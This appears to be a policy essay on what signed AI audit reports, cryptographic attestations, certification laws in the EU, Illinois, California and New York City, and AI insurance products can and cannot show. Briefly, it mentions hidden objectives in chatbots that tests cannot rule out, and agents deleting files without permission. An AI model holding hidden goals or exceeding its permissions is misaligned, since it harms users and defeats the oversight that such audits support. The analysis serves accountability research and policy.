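The other two components are deficient performance and unreasonable expectations. The copied SOC 2 reports that the AICPA has warned about are deficient performance, because existing standards already forbid them. It would be unreasonable to expect a signed test of a chatbot's answers to rule out any hidden objective. No number of test questions can do that, so stricter standards for such tests or more careful testers wouldn't help.

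### Does the analogy hold for cryptographic evidence?

A signature check leaves much less room for poor performance than an audit does. An auditor may be tired, want next year's contract or accept a manager's excuse. None of this affects a computer, which verifies a signature in milliseconds, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the check. People can still perform badly elsewhere, for instance by writing a faulty test program or approving the wrong hash, but the step that resembles an auditor's inspection becomes close to perfect.

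The surveys suggest that flawless checking would remove only a small part of the gap. Deficient performance by auditors accounted for 16% of it in New Zealand, 8% in Britain and 15% in Libya. If signed AI evidence had a similar gap, flawless checking would leave at least 84% of it, the part that comes from weak standards and from expectations that no checker could meet. These proportions may not carry over to AI, where standards are much less mature than in accounting, but immature standards would increase the share that flawless checking can't remove.

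Cryptography might also raise expectations. An auditor can tell the investors who want absolute assurance that nobody can give it, but a cryptographer can offer something close to absolute assurance on the narrow question of whether someone has altered a record. Readers may then extend that certainty to the model's behaviour, much as the British MBA students extended their confidence to subjects the longer audit report had left out. This is easier to do because a signature is either valid or invalid, and it is just as valid on a record of a bad result. An auditor can at least warn readers that something is wrong by signing a qualified opinion.

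The expectation gap could be smaller for signed evidence than for audits, because a signed record can be much more specific than an audit opinion. "This program, run on this file, returned 2.4%" is harder to misread than "true and fair", and a careful reader can see what it omits. But this only helps if people read the statement, and experience with audit reports suggests that most will see only the badge.

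Brundage and colleagues want AI audit reports to follow a standard structure that sets out the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The experiments on longer audit reports give some reason to expect this structure to help readers with those items. They also give a reason to state prominently what the auditor did not examine, since the halo effect appeared there.

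None of these studies directly measures whether cryptographic evidence raises expectations. Quick's review and ACCA's survey both concern financial audits, and Brundage and colleagues propose a system of AI audits without testing how readers would interpret the reports. The prediction therefore rests on analogy, but it would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the 2.4% result either unsigned or with a verified hardware signature. As in Pierce and Kilcommins, everyone would then rate a list of statements, including "nobody has altered this result" and "this chatbot is safe for children." The signature should raise agreement with the first statement. If it also raised agreement with the second, the size of that increase would measure the halo effect.

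## How regulators and courts treat signed evidence

A parent who reads too much into a badge may simply choose the wrong chatbot. A regulator or judge has to decide what a signed document changes in law, and it can have three quite different effects:

- Proof of a fact: a court weighs the document together with the other evidence.
- Presumption of compliance: the authorities treat a legal requirement as met unless somebody shows that it isn't.
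- Basis for liability: the signer may face a penalty or have to pay damages if the document is false.

Under the EU's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification, a court must presume that data under a "qualified" electronic seal are intact and come from the organisation named in the seal. That is almost exactly the lowest claim on the ladder. A qualified seal needs a certificate from a government-supervised provider. The 2.4% record has only an ordinary hardware signature, so a European court could consider it but wouldn't have to make that presumption.

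Since 2017, Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a party in American federal court authenticate a copied file with a written certification, usually based on matching hashes, instead of calling a witness. The other side can still argue that the contents are wrong.

### Self-assessment and outside assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements for areas such as data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The provider often carries out this assessment itself.

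| Kind of high-risk system | Example | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven listed areas, including employment, education and credit | Software that ranks job applicants | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometrics | Face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise an outside body | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety parts of products that already need outside assessment | AI in some medical devices | Usually an outside body, under the product's own rules | August 2, 2028 |

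The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, set these dates, as The National Law Review reported that month. They replaced the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027. An ordinary chatbot like the one in the 2.4% record would probably not be high-risk.

After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which names the system and states that it conforms to the Act and that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility. The provider then adds the CE mark. If an outside body (a "notified body") took part in the assessment, its identification number appears beside the mark. If a job applicant sees a CE mark without a number on the ranking software, the provider has attested to the software's conformity itself, and possibly nobody outside the company has examined it. The attestation is still serious, because a provider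 that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Authorities must presume that a system meets the Act's requirements if it meets a harmonised standard that covers them and that the European Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. The declaration alone doesn't create this presumption, and neither does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because that standard is not harmonised under the Act. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A provider has to argue that its level is appropriate unless the system meets a listed standard for accuracy, in which case an authority that disagrees has to show why the system falls short. The slow progress of these standards was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

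The Act also expressly separates compliance from safety. Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the provider to deal with the danger, even if the provider's declaration was correct.

### What TÜV Rheinland owed the women with PIP implants

An outside assessor gives readers more reason for confidence, but people who are harmed may find that the assessor had promised them very little. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with a CE mark. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, had approved PIP's quality system as its notified body. In 2010 French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel.

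Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants in 2008, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, but had never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. Schmitt argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it wasn't using the approved silicone.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records. It had to take all the necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages from them. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because nobody had shown that TÜV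 Rheinland had such evidence.

The German court accepted in 2020 that a notified body that breaches its duties can be liable to patients, and it sent another PIP case back to a lower court. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Women who had received the same product under the same certificate therefore had different rights depending on where they sued and what they could prove about the inspections.

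EU medical device rules now require surprise audits at least once every five years. The AI Act lets a notified body examine training data and, if other methods prove insufficient, the trained model. But a later reader can't tell from these powers alone whether the assessor used them. The choice of evidence also matters. In the PIP breast implant case, TÜV Rheinland assessed the manufacturer's quality system on paper while the manufacturer used a different material in the factory. An AI assessor might similarly approve a company's testing procedure while the company serves a different model from the one it tested.

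### Illinois: an audit of promises

New York's legislature passed an audit requirement for leading AI developers, but it was dropped during negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois became the first US state to enact such a requirement when its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. The requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

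From January 1, 2028, these developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's safeguards, its protection of unreleased model weights, and its danger thresholds, which the developer chooses.

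Every year the developer must also hire an independent auditor. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that contains these duties, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that gives a novice useful help with any step of making a biological weapon, and another promises to withhold a model only if it can guide a novice through the whole process. If both keep their promises, an auditor could truthfully report that both substantially complied, although the second developer might have released a far more dangerous model. If the first developer then made one exception, it could receive the worse report despite having the safer products.

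A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, which gives developers an incentive to write vague frameworks that are harder to break. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Supporters of the law can point out that publication lets readers compare two companies' frameworks and see which company promised more. Readers who see only the words "independently audited" on both companies' websites can't make that comparison.

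The audit may cover more of safety than this example suggests. The same section of the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. To check a statement such as "our model poses little risk of helping with cyberattacks", an auditor would presumably have to examine evidence about the model as well as the company's procedures. It is still unclear whether auditors will interpret their task this broadly.

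The Act also limits the audit to one section, so the audit does not cover the separate duties to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers. Some descriptions are broader, such as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which says the auditor checks substantial compliance with the Act's requirements.

The auditor must receive all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict notes and copies. The law doesn't expressly mention running tests on the models. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", but doesn't specify whether the auditor should give reasonable or limited assurance. It also doesn't define "substantially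 complied".

Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe the kind of material removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Even the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the redacted copy, so a regulator may have to infer from a signature that the redacted material supports the published conclusion.

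The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The audit duty covers only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, so the penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor and gives injured people no right to sue under it, though they may still have claims under other laws.

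### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two audit laws on September 9, 2026. They mainly regulate the people who offer audits.

SB 813 (text and earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set, by January 1, 2028, criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The law expressly does not require anyone to hire one or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system.

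The companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Under the enacted definition, such an audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. Under an earlier version of SB 813, it would have assessed whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a June version that would also have created an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum.

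| | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody, under these two laws |
| What the auditor examines | Compliance with one section of the law, including the developer's own framework | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
| Access | All reasonably necessary materials | No stated right; the report must disclose gaps in access |
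| What the auditor's signature covers | The results of the audit | A statement that the audit followed the law's rules |
| Who receives the report | The developer, then the state and the public in redacted form | The audited company |

A registered auditor in California must sign and date a statement about how it carried out the audit. That statement could be true even if the audit found serious failures. The report must also include the results and a section on limitations, but the audited company decides who sees them. Licensed accountants can instead follow their own professional standards for the report, as long as it covers the required subject matter.

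Auditors must display their registration number in advertisements, where customers will see it. The state must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement, but the notice goes on the agency's website. The experiments on audit reports found a halo effect, so many customers will probably take the number as a sign of quality.

SB 813's history also shows a legislature changing its mind about the legal effect of a certificate. Suppose a certified medical chatbot gives dangerous advice and an injured user sues the developer:

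- In the March 2025 version, certification was a defence to the claim. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as civil immunity.
- A later version created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The user could still win by proving otherwise.
- Under the enacted law, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

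The final wording treats the audit as one piece of evidence, which seems much closer to what such an audit can support. The earlier versions would have let a private body, paid by the developer, close off or weaken an injured person's claim before anybody knew whether its certificates predicted safe behaviour. The argument for those versions was still reasonable, because developers need a motive to join a voluntary scheme and protection from lawsuits is a strong one.

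California's position may change again. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that in September Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In November the state announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

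### How officials and the press described these laws

The most exaggerated account of the Illinois law came from the trade press. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* said that companies must "prove their most powerful systems are safe before those systems reach the public". The law requires a yearly compliance audit, but release doesn't depend on it. Before releasing a model, a large developer has to publish summaries of its own risk assessments, which is a much weaker requirement than proving the model safe.

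The governor's office made a smaller leap when, according to MeriTalk SLG, it spoke of independent "safety audits of covered AI systems". Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* used similar wording, and even the law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote of audits of AI models. "Safety audit" is defensible because the auditor checks whether a company did the safety work it promised, but "of AI systems" is harder to defend because the law requires an audit of the developer's compliance. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) correctly describe it as a compliance audit in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, and NYU Stern adds that the companies set the standards themselves.

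The errors about California were different. CBS News' headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, described a requirement that SB 813 expressly disclaims. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, was more careful. The title of its *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* suggests that the state will assess the risks, but the text calls the framework voluntary. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) gave the statutory definition of an audit and reported the software industry's objection that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

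These examples are too few to measure how often people misread audit laws, but they show that the misreading can start well before the first audit report. A voter who read only the headlines would expect Illinois auditors in 2028 to certify that AI models are safe, and could reasonably feel misled when the auditors certify something else.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's law on hiring software imposes a narrow audit duty on employers. An auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5. A common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the city's law sets no passing score, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its audit duty, though other laws may still forbid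 it from using the tool.

Few employers published audit reports or the required notices to applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The employers without a report weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no report might use no such software, might have decided that its software falls outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart.

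Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but employers with bad results also had a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't apply to them. This is the same problem as reporting the best of ten test runs, except that the selection is among employers. So the published ratios are poor evidence about hiring software in general, even if every auditor calculated them correctly.

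The city did little to find the missing reports. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city had also received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved.

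Illinois avoids part of this problem by using computing and revenue thresholds to define which companies it covers, which leaves less room for choice. It also requires those companies to file disclosure statements, so the state will have a list of who owes a report. But it shares the other weakness of New York's law, because it doesn't specify how good the result has to be.

### When a signed declaration is false

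The value of a self-attestation depends heavily on what happens to people who sign false ones. US agencies no longer have to collect the government's secure-software attestation form, so the threat of prosecution for signing it falsely now matters less.

The False Claims Act poses a stronger threat. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so avoiding the facts is no defense. A whistleblower who brings a successful case receives a share of the money. In the earlier model of lying, the triple damages raise the loss *L*, and the whistleblower's share raises the chance of discovery *d*, which a signature alone can't do.

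Several settlements concern cybersecurity scores that contractors calculated for themselves. In January 2021, the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its actual score was −142. The company didn't correct the figure until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and paid $4.6 million to settle in 2025. A digital signature on the score of 104 would have passed verification throughout the two and a half years before the correction.

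In another case, the government alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment that did not match any system used for the contracts. Its research corporation settled for $875,000 in 2025 without a finding of liability. An AI company could mislead a regulator in the same way by testing a carefully prepared model that no customer uses. The hash in a signed record would help investigators detect this if they could also obtain the hash of the model in service.

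A false declaration can be costly even if no attack follows. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million in 2025 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented the security of products it sold to federal agencies. The Justice Department maintained that the claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred. The settlement, like Georgia Tech's, left the allegations unproven.

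These cases all depended on federal money. A chatbot company that sells only to the public would face other laws, such as those on fraud and deceptive advertising. Illinois also specifically bans frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but its maximum penalty for a repeat violation, $3 million, is less than MORSECORP paid over a cybersecurity score.

### The legal weight of cryptographic AI evidence

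No regulator appears to give cryptographic evidence about an AI system any special legal weight yet. The eIDAS presumption covers the origin and integrity of data on any subject. The Illinois, California and New York City laws don't mention remote attestation or zero-knowledge proofs, and the signatures they require come from people. Illinois wants developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but a machine-readable file need not be signed or include evidence that its contents are true.

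The closest European rule is in the AI Act. A high-risk system certified under an official EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. A future scheme might include attested hardware, but the presumption still wouldn't extend to the system's accuracy or its treatment of job applicants.

A regulator could still use the 2.4% record as ordinary evidence, and perhaps should, because it is better evidence of which test ran on which file than an unsigned spreadsheet. Cryptographers can't make most of the decisions needed to turn the record into a presumption of compliance. Someone with legal authority would have to choose the test, the number of prompts and the passing limit, specify which hardware to trust, and require the company to show that it serves the tested model.

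The new American laws leave room to start using signed evidence. An organisation that applies for designation in California must list the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use. It could propose attested tests, and the state would have to consider whether its methods met the criteria. In Illinois, an auditor who is not allowed to copy a developer's files could ask to run a secret test in isolated hardware and take away only the signed score. The auditor would then have to describe that method in the report, and a person would still sign the conclusion.

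## How insurers use signed evidence

An underwriter decides whether an insurer should take on a risk, and at what price. The underwriter doesn't need to know whether a chatbot is compliant or safe, only how much the insurer should expect to pay in claims. A signed document is useful as far as it changes that estimate. For toxic answers, the expected cost per year is

$$E = N \times p \times h \times c$$

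where *N* is the number of replies, *p* the share that are toxic, *h* the chance that a toxic answer leads to a claim, and *c* the average cost of a claim. Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million replies a year, and one toxic answer in 100,000 leads to a claim of $50,000. At a toxicity rate of 2.4%, the expected cost is $120,000.

The record's 2.4% figure is evidence only about *p*. Its confidence interval of 1.4% to 4.1% gives a cost between $70,000 and $205,000. The record contains no evidence about *h*, the share of toxic answers that lead to a claim. If that share were one in 10,000, the cost would be $1.2 million.

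### When a certificate should change the price

Insurers also use documents to sort applicants. Suppose 1,000 companies apply for AI cover and 200 of them are bad risks, but the insurer can't tell which. If 90% of the good risks and 70% of the bad ones hold a certificate, then 720 good risks and 140 bad ones are certified, so a certified applicant has a 16% chance of being a bad risk, down from 20%. If only 30% of the bad risks held the certificate, the chance would fall to 8%.

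The next table uses assumed claims of $5,000 a year for a good risk and $50,000 for a bad one. Without any certificates, the average would be $14,000.

| | 70% of bad risks are certified | 30% of bad risks are certified |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a certified applicant is a bad risk | 16% | 8% |
| Chance that an uncertified applicant is a bad risk | 43% | 64% |
| Expected claims from a certified applicant | $12,300 | $8,500 |
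| Expected claims from an uncertified applicant | $24,300 | $33,600 |

Bayes' rule gives the general result. If *C* means that the applicant holds the certificate, then

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid C)}{P(\text{good}\mid C)}=\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})}\times\frac{P(C\mid\text{bad})}{P(C\mid\text{good})}$$

The last fraction contains everything the insurer learns from the certificate. If good and bad risks are equally likely to hold one, the fraction is 1 and the insurer learns nothing. If bad risks are more eager to get certified, as one study of website seals found, a certificate is a reason to charge more.

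A certificate is a useful signal only if companies that are bad risks find it harder to get. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how differences in cost can make a signal useful in this way. Suppose certification saves a company $25,000 a year in premiums. It costs a good risk $3,000, but a bad risk would first have to spend $40,000 a year fixing its systems, so only good risks will want it. If a lenient auditor offers the same certificate to anybody for $3,000, everyone will buy it and insurers will have no reason to give a discount.

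Digital signatures prevent forgery, which helps insurers more when the examination is strict. If 30% of bad risks can pass the examination honestly and half of the rest forge the certificate, 65% of bad risks will have one, and a certified applicant has a 15% chance of being a bad risk. Unforgeable signatures would cut that chance to 8%. If 70% can pass honestly and half of the rest forge the certificate, unforgeable signatures would only cut the chance from 19% to 16%.

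### The case for independent certification

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue that AI companies need a signal of this kind. They draw on the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a "lemon" will pay only an average price for either, so owners of good cars have little reason to sell. Similarly, a company that spends heavily to make its AI trustworthy can't charge more for it if a careless competitor makes the same promises.

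Of 56 people working in venture capital who answered a 2026 survey, 73% thought that a company that handles AI more responsibly will probably do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Publishing more information doesn't solve this problem, because a company that discloses its weaknesses also reveals them to regulators, competitors and people who might sue it. An independent certifier could examine the information and publish only a verdict.

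The argument is a good reason to want an informative certificate, but a certifier still has to design one that bad risks can't easily get. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want to base certification on what happens after people start using a system, including its benefits, rather than on internal procedures or benchmark scores. Insurers would welcome evidence about outcomes, though they have less use for evidence of benefits. A medical chatbot that helps a million people and gravely harms ten may be good for society, but its insurer still has to pay for the harm to those ten. Certifiers would also need records of real harm, which insurers themselves lack.

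### Evidence from cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, has a longer record. Applicants usually fill in a questionnaire about their security. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared customers' answers with their later cyber incidents. Customers that reported hardening their systems, for example by switching off unneeded features, were 5.58 times less likely to have an incident. Those that reported using multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, were only 1.4 times less likely to have one.

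That is surprisingly low, given that Microsoft's study of its own business customers' accounts, also from 2023, found that MFA reduced the risk of account takeover by more than 99%. Both findings can be right, because the two studies measured different things. A company may use MFA on email but not on its servers, or attackers may get in through a software flaw without needing a password. Some companies may also answer "yes" when the true answer is "partly". The insurer sees only the answer, which is a much weaker predictor than the control itself.

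Insurers can scan an applicant's systems from the internet instead of relying on the applicant's answers. Marsh McLennan compared the security firm Bitsight's external data on 365,000 organisations with its own records of incidents and claims, and found that 14 of Bitsight's measures correlated with incidents. In a sample that large, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant, so the number of correlated measures isn't evidence of how well they predict incidents. A clearer figure comes from the insurer Coalition, whose customers with a certain type of Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. Scans also come closer to meeting the signalling condition, because hiding an exposed device takes more work than ticking a box.

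Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations that have five basic kinds of security control. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations may be more likely to join the scheme, so the controls may explain only part of the difference. How much they explain matters to a company deciding whether to adopt them, but less to an insurer, which only needs the certificate to predict claims. It would matter to the insurer too if a large discount attracted careless companies that did the minimum to pass.

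Marsh McLennan, Coalition and Bitsight all sell services based on such data. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, summarises a 2025 study by two independent researchers, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and that their security requirements remained shallow and poorly enforced. So although some controls predict claims quite well, insurers haven't consistently acted on them.

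### Travelers v. International Control Services

In 2022, International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance. Its chief executive signed a statement that the company required multi-factor authentication (MFA) for access to its systems. Travelers issued the policy, and in May a ransomware attack hit ICS.

Travelers said its investigation found that ICS used MFA only on its firewall, not on its servers. In July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. ICS agreed in August, so the attack was not covered and the court didn't have to rule on disputed facts.

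Nobody doubted who had signed the statement. Travelers had accepted it as a reason to offer cover, and when it proved false, the signature helped Travelers withdraw that cover. Under Illinois law, an insurer can void a policy over a false statement in the application if the applicant intended to deceive or if the statement materially affected the insurer's risk, so an honest mistake can be enough.

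An AI company could easily make the same mistake by signing that "a safety filter checks every reply" when one of its products has no filter. If the insurer asked for remote attestation of the filter on each product before issuing the policy, the company would learn about the missing filter before a claim.

### Who excludes AI risks and who covers them

Many insurers have secured the right not to cover AI. Allen counts more than 60 groups of insurers that have filed for AI exclusions, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, AIG and Travelers. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Most filings use standard wording, available since January 2026, that lets an insurer exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from a business's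 general liability policy. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company might lose its cover merely because somebody accused it of using AI.

A filing doesn't always lead to an exclusion. AIG, for instance, has said that it has no current plans to use its own. Other insurers have started to sell explicit cover:

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or condition |
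|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model's performance falling below an agreed level | Insurer and customer agree on the measure beforehand |
| Armilla | Errors, invented answers and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents | Up to $50 million, with AIUC-1 certification |
| AXA XL | Poisoned data, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU AI Act | Only for companies that develop or deploy their own models |
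| CFC | AI risks in seven existing types of policy | Added in June 2026 |

The market is still growing. Recamara (2026) reported CFC's extension of AI cover to intellectual property in September (*CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*), and Rosanes (2026) described Cowbell's AI agent liability policy for small businesses in November (*Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

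Most of the exposure probably lies in older policies that neither include nor exclude AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by AIUC with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations, estimated that such "silent" cover accounts for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. AIUC sells insurance that explicitly covers AI, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and part of a sales campaign. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also think fears about insurability are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims.

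Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. Of the public positions insurers had taken, 53% were explicit cover, 28% silent and 20% exclusions. The researchers relied mostly on product pages and press releases, and caution that these figures describe what insurers advertise, not which claims they would pay. AIUC's materials, for example, appeared to cover 44 of the 55 threats, but an actual policy may be narrower.

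### AIUC-1: one company tests, certifies and insures

AIUC's certificate has the closest connection to insurance. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) describes AIUC-1 as a standard with 51 requirements, covering, for example, how an agent handles passwords, whether its code runs in isolation, and how people supervise it. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the process includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, used the certification to obtain a policy covering what its agents do for customers. There is a yearly audit and quarterly technical testing.

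The testing makes AIUC-1 better evidence about an agent than a certificate for a company's management system. But in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", and that the company seeking certification chooses which agent to submit. A company could certify a simple agent that answers billing questions and sell a far riskier one that issues refunds. It can also meet some of the requirements on safety and effects on society with documents alone.

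Zeltser's larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance, while the applicant chooses the auditor, such as Schellman, that collects the remaining evidence. Certification therefore brings AIUC insurance customers, earns auditors fees and gives the certified company a credential that can reassure corporate buyers. All three would benefit from a high pass rate, at least until claims arrive.

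AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC itself, which gives it a reason to be strict. An ordinary auditor has no such stake. But Leung and colleagues classify AIUC as a managing general agent, a firm that arranges policies backed by other insurers. Those insurers, including some at Lloyd's of London, pay the claims. How much AIUC loses depends on its contracts with them, such as whether its commission falls when claims rise. It would also lose business if its backers withdrew.

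AIUC and the AICPA also announced a joint certification in October 2026. According to Bramwell, they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The AICPA's involvement may improve the auditing, but "independent" is an overstatement if the firm behind the standard also sells the insurance.

To judge AIUC-1 as a signal, an underwriter would want to know how many applicants fail and how often certified agents lead to claims compared with similar uncertified ones. The underwriter can't learn either from the number of simulated attacks.

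### "Insurer-grade" evidence and what underwriters use

Some researchers expect cryptography to produce evidence that insurers can use directly. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a signed certificate that rates an AI system from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. A system used in a hospital might need to score at least 70 on each. The certificate includes a hash of the evidence behind the scores, and the issuer can revoke the certificate. Saparning calls this a "regulator- and insurer-grade instrument".

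The hash would help in a dispute about what the insurer knew when it issued the policy. But much of the evidence consists of documents such as model descriptions and monitoring plans, which the developer may have written. A system that scores 71 on everything and one that scores 95 would both get approval. To set different premiums for them, an insurer would need to know how their claims differ.

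Another proposal uses signed evidence to settle claims instead of to set premiums. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an agent's provider make specific promises, such as never deleting files without permission, and lock up money in a program on a blockchain. If a user proves that the agent broke a promise, the program pays the user. Cryptography is better suited to this than to setting premiums, because it only has to show whether a defined event occurred. When the researchers made agents record permissions and actions in a structured form, they detected violations in 79.8% of the runs that contained them, so about one in five of those runs would lead to no payment. The money comes from the provider and isn't pooled across many customers, which makes it more like a security deposit than ordinary insurance.

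Allen reports that Beazley asks applicants structured questions about how they govern AI, and that Munich Re itself evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, describes some insurers that examine applicants' AI systems and governance before offering cover, and others that are trying policies that pay a fixed amount when a specific AI failure occurs.

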